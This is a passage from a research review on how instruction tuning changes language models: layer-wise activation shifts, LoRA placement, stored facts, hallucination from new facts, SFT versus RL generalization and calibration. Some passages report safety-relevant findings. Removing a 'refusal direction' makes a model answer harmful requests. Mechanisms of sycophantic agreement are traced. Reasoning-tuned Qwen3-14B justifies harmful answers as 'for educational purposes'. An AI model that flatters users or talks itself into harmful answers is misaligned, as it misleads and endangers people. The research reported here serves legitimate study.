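| Mean shift | Distance between the two models' average activations | In a 40-layer model: below 1 for most layers, above 12 by the end |
| Effective rank | How many independent directions the activations use | Steady in the middle and much lower in the last fifth, in both models |
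| Weight change | How far training moved the attention weights | OLMo 2 13B: about 0.05 in early layers, above 0.10 in the last |

The middle of the network hardly changes on these measures, and even the last layer stays fairly close to the original. The mean shift probably exaggerates the difference between them, because activations grow much larger near the output in both models. But cosine similarity, which ignores size, also fell there. For the weight changes, the team tuned the models itself and measured only the attention weights, so that row doesn't show whether the neurons changed.

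A model's next-word prediction also takes shape in the last layers. When the team tried to read the next token directly from each layer of OLMo 2 32B, accuracy stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers, then climbed to over 60% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. If tuning mainly changes which words a model is likely to produce, as the token-by-token comparisons suggest, we would expect to see that change in the last layers.

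### Why training the middle can still work better

The same study then tested where training does the most good. It used *LoRA*, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices, normally in every layer. The team split each model into five blocks and put the added matrices in only some of them, keeping the number of trained weights nearly constant. These are the scores on GSM8K:

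| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best choice of blocks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | Second fifth from the input | 37.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 27% | Middle three fifths | 30% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 29% | Second and third fifths | 32% |

The largest gain is 10.2% according to the study's abstract, but 9.5 percentage points according to the 7B model's scores. Training only the last fifth of the 1B model's layers gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for training all layers. Training only the first fifth also did badly, with 22% for the 13B model.

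These results are less solid than the headline figure suggests. The gains for the two larger models are only about 3 points, and they come from the best of several arrangements. The 7B model also beat the 32B model, which suggests that the training or test settings held the larger models back. GSM8K measures maths, and the study doesn't report whether models trained in the middle follow instructions any better.

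The last layers change most, even if the middle is the better place to train. The study's explanation is that the training signal is strongest near the output, where new information overwrites old, while the middle layers can combine the two. As support, it reports OLMo 2 13B's *perplexity* on the text of IFEval, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Perplexity was 14.53 for the base model, 14.54 after training the middle layers and 14.70 after training every layer. This order fits the explanation, but the differences are tiny.

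A simpler explanation, without overwriting, is that each layer adds to the list it receives, so a change made in layer 20 is still there in layer 64. A large difference at the end may therefore have started much earlier. The last layers can also change how an answer begins more easily than they can repair a calculation that went wrong in earlier layers. This would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that a new output layer made a model safe but recovered only part of the gain in maths. The layers where two models differ most aren't necessarily the best ones to train.

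The team also swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned models. In OLMo 2 13B, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 percentage points, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.2, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences are too small to settle which layers matter, but they show that the base model works with tuned layers without adjustment, so the two models must still represent text in much the same way.

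### Facts, truth, refusal and confidence

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for specific contents inside the models. They used two SFT-only checkpoints, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT and Mistral-7B-Base-SFT-Tulu2, and the base models and released instruct versions. For some experiments they added other model families, using only the instruct models.

To find where a model stores a fact, researchers gave it a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether it was true. They then repeated the run, replacing the activations at one layer and one token with those from "The city of Paris is in France". If the answer moved towards "true", that location carried some of the knowledge. Testing every layer and token this way maps where the model stores such facts.

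The maps for the Llama base model and its SFT-only version were almost identical, with correlations between 0.979 and 0.998 on seven datasets. The SFT-only Mistral gave similar results on all but one dataset, where it answered too badly for the method to work. The team set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing them, which hides small differences but would still reveal a fact that had moved to another layer. One dataset used facts from the tuning data, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The base model had surely learned most of these already, so the result doesn't show where a new fact would be stored.

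Activations copied from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. So the tuned model can still use the base model's representations of facts, and has also developed new ones.

For truth, the team computed

direction = average activations for true statements − average activations for false statements

and used it to classify new statements. The base model's direction worked as well in the SFT-only Llama as that model's own, at 85.3% and 84.5% on statements about cities. It could also change the model's answers. When the researchers used it to shift the activations for "The city of Paris is in France", the SFT-only model called the statement false with a probability of 0.99. They had to leave the SFT-only Mistral out of this part because it did no better than guessing.

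Refusal changed more. The team computed a direction from harmful and harmless requests in the same way, then added it to make a model refuse or removed it to make the model comply. This is what happened with the released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Direction taken from | Harmless requests refused after adding it | Harmful requests refused after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 98% |
| The instruct model itself | 100% | 1% |
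| The SFT-only model | 98% | 36% |
| The base model | 8% | 95% |

The base model's direction has almost no effect here, and Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes how a model represents refusal. The evidence for supervised tuning alone is mixed. Adding the base model's direction did affect the SFT-only model, making it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Removing the SFT-only model's own direction lowered its refusals of harmful requests only from 99% to 79%, which suggests that no single direction controls them. The researchers also had to use a different prompt template for the base model and took its direction from a different token, which could explain part of the mismatch.

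They were less successful at explaining confidence. Some neurons in the last layer, called *entropy neurons*, can raise or lower a model's confidence in its next token without changing which token is most likely. The team picked out ten in each model. The Llama base model and its SFT-only version shared all ten, and the Mistral pair shared eight. The team concludes that these neurons don't explain why tuned models differ in confidence. But it identified them from their weights alone, and the same neurons might respond more or less strongly after tuning.

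### How a model reads the instruction

Du and colleagues left instruction following for later work because they found it hard to define and to test in a base model. Wu, Yao and colleagues had tried to study it earlier, in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (2023). They compared the original LLaMA with Vicuna, a version tuned on conversations, and compared Mistral-7B with Instruct-v0.1, its SFT-only version. They estimated how much removing each prompt word would lower the probability of each response word, then scored how widely each prompt word influenced the response.

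Instruction words had higher influence scores in Vicuna than in LLaMA on all three sets of requests, for example 1.56 against 1.27 on LIMA's. Their scores were also higher when Vicuna followed the request than when it didn't. This doesn't show that stronger influence causes better answers, since a response that ignores the instruction depends on it less anyway. Wu and colleagues also found that attention heads in the first eight layers linked more words to instruction verbs such as "write" and "classify" after tuning. In LLaMA's later layers, the difference from ordinary verbs was not statistically significant.

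*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) found that adding an instruction to a sentence changed attention even in the base model, LLaMA, though mostly in the early layers. In the tuned models, Alpaca and Vicuna, the effect stayed strong in the later layers, which are closer to the output.

More recent work tries to find the parts responsible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copied the weights of single heads and neurons from released Llama instruct models into their base models. They first computed a direction for a requirement, such as writing only in capital letters, by comparing the tuned model's activations with and without that instruction. They then measured how much of it each copied part brought back:

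share restored = (match with the part copied in − match in the base model) / (match in the tuned model − match in the base model)

The match is how closely the activations point in the chosen direction. For capital letters, the results suggest that neurons in the early layers start the signal, attention heads in the middle layers collect it and pass it on, and neurons in the late layers turn it into words. Disabling a few of the middle heads badly impaired the tuned model, but restoring those heads alone did little for the base model. Restoring the early neurons did much more. Here too, the source of the behaviour lies far from the layers that differ most.

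Sun and colleagues found the same three steps for all six requirements they studied, but the steps mostly involved different neurons, so the study did not reveal one general mechanism for obeying instructions. The 2,000 early neurons found for one requirement usually helped most with that requirement. The other requirements in IFEval gave signals too weak to analyse, so this explanation may apply only to the simpler cases.

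In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) compared the OLMo 2 base model with its SFT and DPO checkpoints. Their prompts give an instruction, such as to state an adjective's antonym or comparative form, followed by the adjective. They copied the activations at the last token of the instruction into a run where a filler token replaced it. This made the right answer rank higher, so those activations already summarized the task before the model processed the adjective.

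The base model did this too. A simple classifier could use these activations to tell the tasks apart more than 98% of the time, before and after tuning. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuning is needed for this summary to select the right processing in later layers. Their evidence is indirect. For antonyms in the 1B model, the most effective combinations of layers usually included one of the first two layers before tuning and one of the last two after it. If they are right, this is close to what response tuning suggested from the model's behavior: a base model can recognize what is being requested but doesn't reliably act on it.

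*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that instructions and examples in a prompt mostly engage different attention heads. In base models, the heads used only for instructions were several layers deeper than those used for examples. After post-training, the two groups were at almost the same depth, and the heads for examples had barely changed.

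### Small changes, large effects

These comparisons can establish whether stored facts have moved and whether a tuned model reuses mechanisms it had before tuning. But a small internal change can make a large difference to what a model does, so they can't show that tuning has little effect on behaviour.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their released instruct versions. They told the models something false, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and checked whether the models repeated it or relied on what they had learned in training. Head overlap in the table is the number of attention heads important in both versions, divided by the number important in at least one.

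| Model | Head overlap | Base model follows the false claim | Instruct model follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 67.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.60 | 64.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 87.0% | 36.9% |

Mostly the same attention heads determine whether a model follows a false claim before and after tuning, but the outcome is very different. Switching off five of these heads in the Gemma base model lowered the share of false claims it followed by 83 percentage points, while switching off random heads in the late layers did almost nothing. Slightly changing the strength of a few such heads could therefore have a large effect. The improvement from tuning was narrow. When the researchers expanded the same false claim into a short, confident passage, the instruct models followed it between 88% and 99% of the time.

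A similar pattern appears when models agree with a user's mistaken opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the heads involved already exist in the Llama-3.1-8B base model. But the ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect in the instruct model (0.116) as in the base model (0.051).

Pandere and colleagues expect that tools for inspecting or steering a base model will also work on its tuned version. The results for the truth direction support this, but those for the refusal direction show that the tools can fail to transfer for the kind of behaviour developers most want to control.

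Results from small models may not hold for large ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studied how a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. Ten attention heads accounted for the whole effect in the smallest models, but only 28% to 40% in models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. The studies that traced instruction following or false claims to particular parts of a model mostly used models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, so these behaviors may depend on many more parts in the assistants people use.

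## Does instruction tuning teach new facts or better reasoning?

Comparisons of activations suggest that tuning doesn't change where a model stores facts. But instruction data usually contain some facts that the base model never learned, and the loss trains the model to state these too. By 2023, several researchers suspected that this would teach models to *hallucinate*, or state something false as if it were true.

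### Facts the model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this suspicion. They turned entries in Wikidata, an online database, into short questions and checked which ones PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, could already answer. They put each question in ten prompts, each beginning with four other questions and their answers. For every prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, then used these answers to sort the questions into four groups.

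| Group | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with every prompt | Not needed | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | Not needed | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
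| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The team then tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it could reproduce most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference to that accuracy.

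With more training, the model learned the unknown facts too, and its accuracy on other questions fell. When half of the training facts were unknown, accuracy went from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. A simple formula fitted the results across all the datasets:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all training facts)

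By this formula, a model that completely learned a dataset of known facts would score 44.2%, and one that completely learned a dataset of unknown facts would score 28.6%.

Tuning on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on facts that the model could reliably recall before. A model tuned only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions about highly known facts when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. A model tuned only on highly known facts stayed above 98% on the same questions.

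Tuning on maybe-known facts gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for tuning on highly known facts. On maybe-known test questions, the accuracies were 69.9% and 60.1%. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their facts from pretraining, but that tuning teaches more than style, because the choice of examples affects how well a model uses what it knows.

The experiment tested one model on answers of a few words. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), later studies found that unfamiliar facts also increase hallucination in long responses and when they appear in ordinary instruction data. Gekhman and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers took such findings into account by keeping their tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

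### Why one new fact can damage others

If a base model doesn't know where Benedict is, a training example that gives the location shows it a confident answer to a question it can't answer. The original suspicion was that, after enough such examples, the model may learn to produce a plausible name whether or not it knows the right one. Two findings by Gekhman and colleagues support this. The loss of accuracy spread to seven kinds of question absent from training, so learning where places are could make the model worse at saying who founded something. And when they replaced the answers the model didn't know with "I don't know", longer training no longer lowered accuracy on the questions the model still answered.

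*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two further findings. When a tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, its response resembles those paired with unfamiliar questions in its training. After a model learns a new fact, it also becomes more likely to give that fact's answer in unrelated contexts. The first finding fits the habit explanation, but the second suggests that the new fact itself interferes with the model's answers to other questions.

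*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compared the habit explanation with two others, limited capacity and interference between facts, and found that interference was a main cause. In one experiment, a model learned that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, and then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece caused no such mistakes, even when the model learned many similar facts. If the habit of answering without knowledge were the main cause, the meaningless label should have caused as many mistakes as the city-like name.

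This is good evidence that habit isn't the whole explanation, but it relies on invented places, and Gekhman and colleagues chose real facts because they worried that invented ones might behave differently. The two explanations may also apply to different errors. Habit would explain why a model makes up an answer it never knew, while interference would explain why it loses one it had. Interference would also explain why the damage in Gekhman and colleagues' study was smaller for new kinds of question, where the formula subtracts 3.0 points instead of 8.3.

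Developers can reduce interference without giving up the new facts. The 2026 study did this with self-distillation, which trains the model to stay close to its own earlier outputs. When the model didn't need to learn new facts, keeping some groups of parameters fixed also reduced hallucination without hurting task performance.

### Copying a stronger model

Two earlier studies reached more pessimistic conclusions about what tuning can teach. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that tuning open models to imitate ChatGPT improved their style and instruction following, but did not bring comparable gains in factual accuracy, programming or problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing these shortcomings. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) concluded that instruction tuning adds neither knowledge nor skills.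 Models tuned with LoRA mainly learned how to begin a response and which words suit the style. Tuning all the weights damaged the model's knowledge, and the model sometimes copied words from similar training examples into answers where they were wrong.

The findings on facts have held up well. Borrowing words from similar examples looks much like the interference that the 2026 study found between similar names. The claim about skills has not held up, at least as a general rule. Raghavendra and colleagues' maths scores kept rising with more examples, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports a far larger gain from training a base model on a stronger model's solutions. Training on 20,480 maths problems with solutions from Qwen3-32B raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 14.7% to 66.0% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. This was also imitation, but the solutions included long written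 reasoning, and the team kept only those with correct answers.

A model can also learn more from an example of reasoning than from an example of a fact. It can't work out that Benedict is in Hubbard County from what it knows about other places, so it has to memorise that fact separately. The steps in a calculation, however, recur in thousands of other problems.

### Do instruct models reason worse than base models?

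In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) question whether released assistants have gained much reasoning ability from tuning. They compared eight base models with their instruct versions. They gave each model 20 attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called *pass@20*. The table gives some of the results on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, with and without eight worked examples in the prompt.

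| Model | Base, no examples | Instruct, no examples | Base, eight examples | Instruct, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters) | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Without examples in the prompt, the gap was largest for Llama 3 70B, whose instruct model scored 32.67 percentage points below the base model. (The abstract calls this a drop of 32.67%, but relative to the base model's score, it is 36%.) With examples, the instruct models nearly matched the base models or scored slightly higher. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that instruct models rely on particular prompts more than on reasoning.

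However, the comparison was uneven. Each of the base model's 20 attempts began with a different first token, which let them take different routes. The instruct model sampled at a temperature of 0.05, where it nearly always picks its most probable token, so its attempts were probably almost identical. This makes a large difference to pass@20. A model with only a 10% chance of solving each problem per independent attempt would solve about 88% of problems in 20 tries, while a model that repeats the same attempt gains nothing from the extra tries.

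The base and instruct models also answered in different formats. The instruct models had to put both their reasoning and their answer into JSON, while the base models wrote freely and a small language model extracted the answer. Without examples, the instruct version of Kimi K2 did worse on school maths than the smallest model in the study, yet it scored 94.2% on MATH-500, which has harder problems. These scores suggest a problem with the instruct models' output, such as answers in the wrong form, rather than poor reasoning.

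The scoring program also affected the results. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points higher than the instruct version with one program and 0.8 points higher with another.

Munjal and colleagues also used two tests meant to show whether the skills carry over. On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 51.7% without an example and 61.6% with one, while the instruct version scored 44.9% and 42.5%. So examples didn't always help the instruct models catch up. But the base models' attempts were again more varied, and the results probably contain a copying error, since the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories.

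The other test changes MATH-500 problems so that familiar methods no longer work. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 59.8% on the original problems and 22.2% on the changed ones. Munjal and colleagues give no matching scores for the base models, so we can't tell whether tuning caused the drop. Changing the scoring program also cut Qwen3 14B's drop from 38 points to 16.

The study therefore shows that large base models can find a correct answer to almost any school maths problem within 20 varied attempts, not that tuning harms reasoning. This finding fits the evidence that tuning makes existing abilities more reliable.

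### Changing the rules after training

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether training had taught a rule or only familiar answers. One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24, using each exactly once. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, the prompt gave their values as 11, 12 and 13.

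Suppose the cards are jack, 2, 4 and 8. Under the training rule the jack counts as 10, so 10 + 2 + 4 + 8 makes 24. Under the new rule it counts as 11, so the same sum makes 25, and a correct answer is (11 − 2 × 4) × 8. A model that has only memorised the old rule will still write 10 + 2 + 4 + 8.

The other task was to follow directions through city streets. In training, the model chose compass directions such as "northeast", and in the test it had to choose turns such as "slightly left". The team first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some supervised tuning, then continued with either more of it or reinforcement learning, using equal computing power. These are the results under the new rules:

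| Task | Before the second stage | After more supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More supervised tuning made the model worse under the new rules every time. In the text version of navigation, it almost stopped making correct moves. Reinforcement learning helped every time, but its gains in the card game were small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. The gain was about half a point with one check and six points with ten.

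Chu and colleagues still found supervised tuning useful. When they skipped it and went straight to reinforcement learning, every run failed, because the untuned model's responses rambled and the program couldn't find an answer to reward. But after too much supervised tuning, the model kept following the old rule even after reinforcement learning.

### Varied instructions and written reasoning

Several teams have since tried to find out how much of the failure came from the training data. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game and added a test in which the prompt gave a new rule but the scoring program still used the old one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tuned on answers alone, succeeded 68% of the time, nearly as often as on the original task (71%). It had learned the game but was ignoring the prompt's statement of the rule, a rule that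 had never changed during training.

Lin and colleagues then varied the card values across training examples, added written reasoning, or did both. The table shows how often the same Llama model succeeded.

| Training | Face cards worth 10 | All worth 5 | Worth 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
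| Written reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| Written reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

The team mainly blames the unchanging prompt, and training on varied rules did teach the model to read the card values. But on the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, the model scored only 6% when trained with varied rules alone, compared with 86% when trained with written reasoning alone. That rule also required the model to calculate with unfamiliar numbers, because no training rule gave a card a value above 10. Varied instructions mattered more in a second task, a puzzle about pushing boxes. When arbitrary symbols replaced the names of the moves, Qwen2.5-7B tuned on written reasoning succeeded only 22% of the time, compared with 100% when its training also used varied names.

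These results show that supervised tuning can teach rules that carry over, but not that it can replace reinforcement learning, because the written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the team had first trained with reinforcement learning on each task. The team also picked the best version of each model by its average score on these same tests.

### More solutions and longer training

Earlier comparisons may also have been unfair because supervised tuning had less data than reinforcement learning. In the setup of *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning produces eight solutions per maths problem, while the usual supervised dataset contains one. With one solution per problem, supervised tuning of Qwen2.5-7B did worse than reinforcement learning on twelve tests outside maths. It came close to matching reinforcement learning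 when given as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. Adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers let it match reinforcement learning, perhaps because many of their steps were still sound.

Supervised tuning beat reinforcement learning when 90% of its training solutions came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% came from the larger Qwen3-14B. The supervised model was again learning mostly from solutions that reinforcement learning had helped produce.

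Some of the difference between the methods on these tests also comes from format. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the model trained with reinforcement learning 45.7%, and a model tuned on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the last model was almost certainly giving answers that the program couldn't read.

Stopping training too early can be just as misleading. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that scores on programming, science and IFEval often fell early in training on maths and later rose above the base model's. Qwen3-14B-Base started at 64.2% on IFEval and reached 68.9% after eight passes through the data. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through about 2,500 problems also produced a higher AIME score (61.7%) than one pass through about 20,000 (48.0%).

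### Why long worked solutions are different

When the training target is only a final answer, the model has to get from question to answer within a few tokens, and the loss rewards any shortcut that works on the training examples. In a card game where jacks count as 10, one such shortcut is to treat every jack as a 10. When the target includes the reasoning, the model is trained to write down the jack's value and then calculate with that number. If a new rule changes the jack's value, the first step gives a different number, but the rest of the method still works.

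Long reasoning also contains failed attempts, checks and fresh starts, which a tidy solution leaves out. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models trained only on the shortest correct path never learned to go back after a mistake, while models trained with reinforcement learning did.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* isolated this part by training on the same problems and final solutions with and without the long reasoning before them. It also used human-written solutions, which were often short or missing steps, and long reasoning about Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. These are the scores for Qwen3-14B-Base:

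| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming | Graduate-level science | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long reasoning and final solutions | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long reasoning about Countdown | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The final solutions were written out step by step, but training on them barely improved the AIME score. The Countdown result is the most informative, because the game involves only simple arithmetic, yet training on it nearly tripled the score on competition problems. The model must have learned something about how to search for an answer, or learned to use a method it already had. Training on human-written solutions, which was common in earlier studies, made the model worse on every test in the table,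 so those studies may have underestimated supervised tuning.

Longer solutions don't always give better results. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports improvements after removing the solutions that branched most often into new attempts. Yu and colleagues also warn that long solutions differ from short ones in several ways, including their structure and the model that wrote them, so length may not cause the gains.

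The same persistence can weaken a model's refusals. After training on the long maths reasoning, Qwen3-14B more often reasoned its way to answering harmful requests, for example by concluding that the answer was "for educational purposes". A rule-based check found such justifications in 67.3% of its responses, compared with 31.0% after training on final solutions only and 6.3% for the base model.

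Researchers still disagree about whether instruction tuning creates new reasoning ability. Yu and colleagues cite one study in which ten examples with corrupted content were enough to improve reasoning substantially, which suggests that the model mainly needed to see the form of the examples. They also cite studies in which supervised tuning increased the number of problems a model could solve, even when the tuned and untuned versions both had many attempts, which is harder to explain as a change of form.

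The benefit also depends on the base model. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* trained four Qwen3 base models on the same long solutions. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse, and kept writing very long answers. Like the models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023, it had learned the style of a stronger model's answers without gaining that model's ability.

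## Does a tuned model know what it does not know?

A language model's mistakes do less harm if its confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. A program that answers customers' questions could then pass the doubtful ones to a person. This works only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Base models are often close to calibrated, while released assistants tend to be overconfident. It is less clear how much of that change comes from instruction tuning.

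### Measuring calibration

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways. For a multiple-choice question, they usually take the probability of the token for the chosen option. For an open question, they can average the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or sample many answers and count how many agree. They can also ask the model how sure it is. These methods often give different results for the same model.

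The usual measure of poor calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = the sum over all bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 100 answers and two bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to the error |
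|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% confidence | 40 | 55% | 20 (50%) | 5 points | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| 70% or above | 60 | 90% | 45 (75%) | 15 points | 0.6 × 15 = 9 |

The error is 11 percentage points, which many papers write as 0.11.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that guesses among four options and gives each a probability of 25% is almost perfectly calibrated, but it is equally confident in every answer. *AUROC* measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

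### Models that had only supervised tuning

Dolly's developers made it from a base model, Pythia, by instruction tuning alone, so comparing the two directly tests the effect of tuning. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) gave both models sentences from medical abstracts and asked whether each described a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

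| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B | 25.1% | 0.131 |
| Dolly 7B | 24.0% | 0.363 |
| Pythia 12B | 23.1% | 0.149 |
| Dolly 12B | 21.2% | 0.564 |

Tuning made the models much more confident but no more accurate. However, none of them could do the task, and their accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Pythia's error was low because it spread its probability almost evenly over the options. The experiment therefore shows that tuning made the models confident in near-random guesses, but it doesn't show how tuning affects a model that has some idea of the answer. The paper also counts a model named qwen-7b-base as instruction-tuned, so its results for that model are best left aside.

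In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked calibration during tuning. They trained LLaMA-7B for three passes on either Alpaca data, which a model wrote, or the same amount of OpenAssistant data, which volunteers wrote. They then tested it on predicting ordinary text, completing names in Wikipedia sentences and answering MMLU questions. Calibration generally got worse with each pass, and Alpaca worsened it more. On MMLU, one pass through OpenAssistant improved calibration, but further passes quickly made it worse. Training with LoRA instead of changing all the weights prevented most of the decline.

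Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its examples are too similar, though they admit this is mostly intuition. They have better evidence that repetition does harm, and this evidence suggests the model was overfitting a small dataset. Three passes of reinforcement learning from human feedback on top of the Alpaca tuning did no significant further damage.

There is also a theoretical reason why supervised tuning might leave calibration intact. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, start from the loss that pretraining and instruction tuning share. Suppose that on many questions a model gives 70% to one answer and 30% to the only alternative, but the first answer is right just 60% of the time. Its average loss is

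−0.6 × log 0.7 − 0.4 × log 0.3 = 0.696

If the model assigned the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, the loss would be 0.673. Training that lowers the loss should therefore correct the overconfidence, provided the model can estimate before it starts writing how likely it is to give each answer. DPO and reinforcement learning optimise different objectives, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

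To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and instruct models were often overconfident. Base models that reasoned in writing before answering maths questions were also poorly calibrated, as the theory predicts, because they couldn't predict at the start what answer they would reach. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the DPO version was very poorly calibrated, and the base model and the SFT-only version were both better.

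The theory gives reason to expect calibration only on questions like those in the training data. An instruction dataset is small and typically pairs each question with a single confident answer. After several passes through the data, a model can lower its loss by giving those answers a probability near 100%, which does nothing to calibrate its confidence on other questions. This would explain why Zhu and colleagues saw little harm, or even a benefit, after one pass and more harm after three.

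In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 after every stage of training. They asked it 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
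|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After supervised tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues stress that supervised tuning quadrupled the confident errors. It also doubled the confident correct answers, so a confident answer became about twice as likely to be wrong, which is still a loss of calibration. If the average probability is a fair measure of confidence, at most 5% of these answers should be wrong, and only the base model meets that limit.

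The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper's tables give three different counts of confident errors for the same Llama base model (63, 38 and 23). In a second family, built on Mistral, supervised tuning cut confident errors from 186 to 13. The tuned model had started to answer in full sentences, and the less predictable wording lowered the average probability. With the threshold at 0.80, the tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (6.62% against 6.02%).

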